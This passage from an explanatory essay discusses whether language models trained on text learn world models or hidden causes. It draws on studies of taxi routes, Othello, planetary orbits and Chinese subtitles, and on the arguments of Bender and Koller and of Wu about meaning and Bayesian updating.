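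A better reason to prefer formality over matching is that formality can be independent of country. If 20% of texts from each country are formal, then 20% of British texts but 80% of American ones are matched, so matching depends on country. A learner that prefers independent causes would choose formality. But that preference is an additional assumption, since both descriptions make the same predictions.

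### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the true states and rules if its next-token predictions are exactly right about which tokens are legal, but being nearly right is not enough. Their example is a version of Connect 4 in which play continues until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that always gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7, whatever the state of the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

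They found a similar gap in transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. One model was trained on the shortest routes between intersections and another on random walks through the streets.

| Test | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely next turn is legal | About 100% | About 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.50 |
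| Distinction (share of true differences found) | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The first model found the shortest route to a new destination 97% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with legal turns that it had given a low probability, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. With 10% replaced, the share fell to 6%.

The compression test is strict. A pair of routes to the same place scores zero if the model allows even one continuation after one route but not after the other, and any turn with a probability above 1% counts as allowed. Scattered small errors could therefore produce a low score. To check whether such errors explained the result, Vafa and colleagues added random errors to directions from the true map, at the same rate as the random-walk model's errors. They reconstructed one street map from these directions and another from the model's. The map from the model's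 directions had impossible streets and was much further from the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

The random-walk model nevertheless handled detours well, and a transformer trained on random games of Othello passed both tests. Shortest routes rarely show what to do after a wrong turn, so a model can predict them well without a full map. The results give reason to doubt that low loss implies a correct internal state, but they don't show that networks never learn one.

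### Copying a name or identifying a book

A network can predict well without representing the hidden cause. In the Dursley and Wonka corpus, copying the name after "Mr." works as well as inferring which book the text comes from. The stored name could count as a representation of the book, since the two carry the same information in this corpus, but by that standard any useful clue would represent whatever it was a clue to.

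A richer corpus would distinguish a network that represents the book behind a text from one that only copies names. Suppose "chocolate", "factory" and "Wonka" all indicate one book, and knowing the book helps predict names, places and plot. A network that represents the book should reach much the same internal state from any of these clues, and that state should affect all of the predictions. Researchers could copy the state produced by "chocolate factory" into the network as it processes a neutral text, then check whether it predicts "Wonka" after "Mr." A network that only copies names should not make that prediction.

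The language neurons come close to this pattern, since many different German words activate the same neuron, which affects many predictions. Li and colleagues' "learned" condition suggests also checking whether the network worked out a fact itself. They note that simple statistics of which words occur together already contain rough linear models of facts such as which city is a country's capital, so finding such a fact in a network's activations may reveal little about what the network has worked out.

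### Topics, authors and the octopus

Authors seem to be causes in the world, since they would exist even if the document didn't, but topics that are only patterns of words do not. The distinction isn't sharp, since a real storm can lead someone to write an article about storms. Even then, a topic variable represents the storm only if the network connects it to more than storm vocabulary.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that no amount of text could teach a model to connect words to the world. They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which concerns something outside language. In their best-known illustration, an octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to predict the messages between two people on separate islands. It can imitate small talk. But when one of them describes how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus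 can't tell what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, because it has never observed either.

The case is strong because the octopus in it has unlimited skill at prediction. The octopus could even infer latents perfectly. It might sort the messages into two kinds and know exactly how likely each was, yet have no way to find out that one kind was about food.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, turn part of this argument into mathematics. If *M* is what a speaker means, *U* the words and *C* the context, then

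$$H(M\mid U)=H(M\mid U,C)+I(M;C\mid U).$$

The left-hand side is how uncertain the meaning is to someone who has only the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains for a listener who also knows the context, and the second is how much the context reduces the uncertainty. If "It's cold in here" is equally likely to be a request to close the window or to fetch a blanket, no reader who has only those words can guess the right one more than half the time.

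The test used about 905,000 lines from Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which leave out a pronoun. A classifier had to use the activations of six models to predict which of 12 pronouns the speaker meant. The highest accuracy theoretically possible was about 93%. A simple rule, copying the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessing "I", was right 85% of the time, and the models did little better.

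The limit also applies to a person who reads a single subtitle. Cheng and Cotterell's definition of context also includes the earlier conversation, which a document often supplies. If the previous sentence mentions an open window, the request becomes clearer. Inferring a document's hidden causes can therefore recover some of the missing context, but only if it left a trace in the text.

Other replies to Bender and Koller challenge their definition or their premise about text:

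- *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts the argument under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not others.
- *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports that models can learn to emulate meaning in artificial languages whose expressions mean the same thing in every context. Natural languages are not like that.
- *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that word representations learned from text can be mapped onto representations learned from images. So text does contain information about how things outside it are related. An octopus with no images would still have nothing to apply the mapping to.

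*LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a 2022 survey in which specialists in language processing split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The most capable models now also learn from images and human feedback. Bender and Koller allow that such training could teach a model some meaning, so these models' abilities don't refute their claim that text alone cannot.

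### What a fixed label leaves out

Other researchers could accept all of this and still call latent inference only a first step, because a model of the world should represent how things change and what would happen if someone intervened. A reader can know that a text is about football, for example, without knowing what happens after a corner kick.

Next-word prediction doesn't guarantee this, so Teoh, Tomar and Ahn (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a network to also predict its own next internal state. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* explains that some changes in a network's internal state don't affect its output, so its internal dynamics can drift arbitrarily in those ways even if it predicts tokens perfectly. Such a network could make mistakes if it had to continue from its own internal states without producing text.

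The main counterargument is that a fixed label can stand for a rule for how something changes. In Xie and colleagues' theory, the concept is a table of transition probabilities, so identifying it means learning how the hidden state moves. Whether a real network has learned a general rule or a collection of special cases is an empirical question.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed a test of whether a model has learned a supposed state of the world in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They train the model further on small new tasks whose answers depend only on that state. If the model has learned the state, it should give the same answers for inputs with the same state and usually different answers for inputs with different states.

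A transformer trained on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Researchers then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The formulas that fitted the transformer's answers were nonsensical and differed from one sample of solar systems to another, whereas the search recovered the correct law from a model given the true state.

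The test was somewhat unfair. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the positions contain little evidence about the size of the force. But the orbits do show the effect of distance, and the formulas did not capture that either. The transformer seems to have learned to continue orbits without learning a law it could apply to other questions.

In Othello, networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same legal moves. A network trained to reconstruct the board often produced one with misplaced pieces but the correct legal moves. Similarly, a network trained on documents might treat two authors with different beliefs as the same if the difference rarely affected the next word.

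Even a good model of how the world changes might not be enough for understanding. *Beyond World Models* (2025) uses three cases from philosophy to argue that human understanding involves more than representing states and their transitions. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further and calls a world model "a representation without a practice", whose significance depends entirely on how people interpret and use it. Both papers object to equating world models with understanding or meaning, so a network could have a world model even if they are right.

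### Concepts that updating presupposes

Wu (2026) raises a different problem in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*. Bayes' rule redistributes probability over a fixed set of possibilities. It doesn't add possibilities or give them meaning. In the two-author example, each "whilst" made the first author more probable, but both authors were given at the start, and someone with no idea what an author is could have done the same arithmetic.

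Wu's main concern is causation. Following the philosopher David Hume, Wu argues that updating does not explain three parts of a causal judgement: where the idea of one event making another happen comes from, how a thinker applies that idea to new cases, and how believing a claim differs from merely supposing it. Hume thought the idea of causation came from a feeling of expectation that develops after many similar experiences.

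A correct posterior is not enough, because a system can compute it without using it. In a simple construction, the task is to repeat an input bit if a hidden bit is 0 and flip it if the hidden bit is 1. Two systems see one solved example, infer the hidden bit and report its probability correctly. One then uses the inferred bit to do the task, while the other always repeats the input and so fails whenever the hidden bit is 1. The Gemma model trained on users' true preferences similarly encoded information about the user that it barely used.

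Wu also points out that a model trained only on text learns about events through reports, and people don't report events in proportion to how often they happen. For example, few writers mention that a banana is yellow, so a model could predict their reports perfectly and still misjudge the colours of fruit.

One reply is that concepts get their content from their role in a larger system. Wu discusses a program that learned laws containing an initially meaningless symbol, which came to mark interventions as the program learned. Wu accepts this as real learning, but argues that it adds something to Bayesian updating and does not explain why causes seem to compel their effects.

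A more direct reply for language models is that they update while reading a prompt, over possibilities that pretraining has already shaped. Implicit Bayesian inference therefore can't explain where a model's concepts came from, but pretraining might. Wu agrees that adjusting a network's weights differs from Bayesian updating, and leaves open whether a model trained on text could have the idea of causation.

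### A coin, a topic and an author's beliefs

The definitions lead to different verdicts on three latents that a network might infer:

| Definition | Coin's bias | Document's topic | Author's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of any process that could generate the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, including "learned" and "emergent" | No | Doubtful | Possible |
| Same state gives same answers on new tasks (Vafa and colleagues) | Only for the counts | Testable | Testable if the beliefs are known |
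| Model of how the physical world changes | No | No | Not by themselves |

The coin separates the most permissive definition from the others. A network can encode the posterior over the bias perfectly, but this latent is not "learned" in Li and colleagues' sense, because the average of the tosses is a simple function of the input. Nor is it "emergent", because the forecast for the next toss is the posterior's mean. The test on new tasks requires a state that the input determines. Tosses determine the counts but not the bias, so the test could show only that the network groups sequences by their counts. The 2024 compression and distinction tests would reveal nothing, because both heads and tails are always legal.

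A topic fails the "learned" condition if the network can find it by adding up a fixed score for each word. A topic might pass if the text is a satire that describes an election in the language of a cookery book, because word counts would point to the wrong subject and the network would have to combine the words in a less obvious way to find the right one. Even then, the topic would only identify what the text was about. It would count as a model of change only if it selected rules for how events like elections unfold.

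An author's beliefs have the best chance of meeting the demanding definitions, because they can change and affect what people do. A network that tracked the Bristol traveller's belief in a rail strike and used it to predict the journey would have a causal model of part of a person's mind. Nobody has shown this for a large model reading ordinary text. Even a network that did this would model the traveller rather than the railway. If the strike never happened, it would predict the story correctly by representing the traveller's false belief about the trains.
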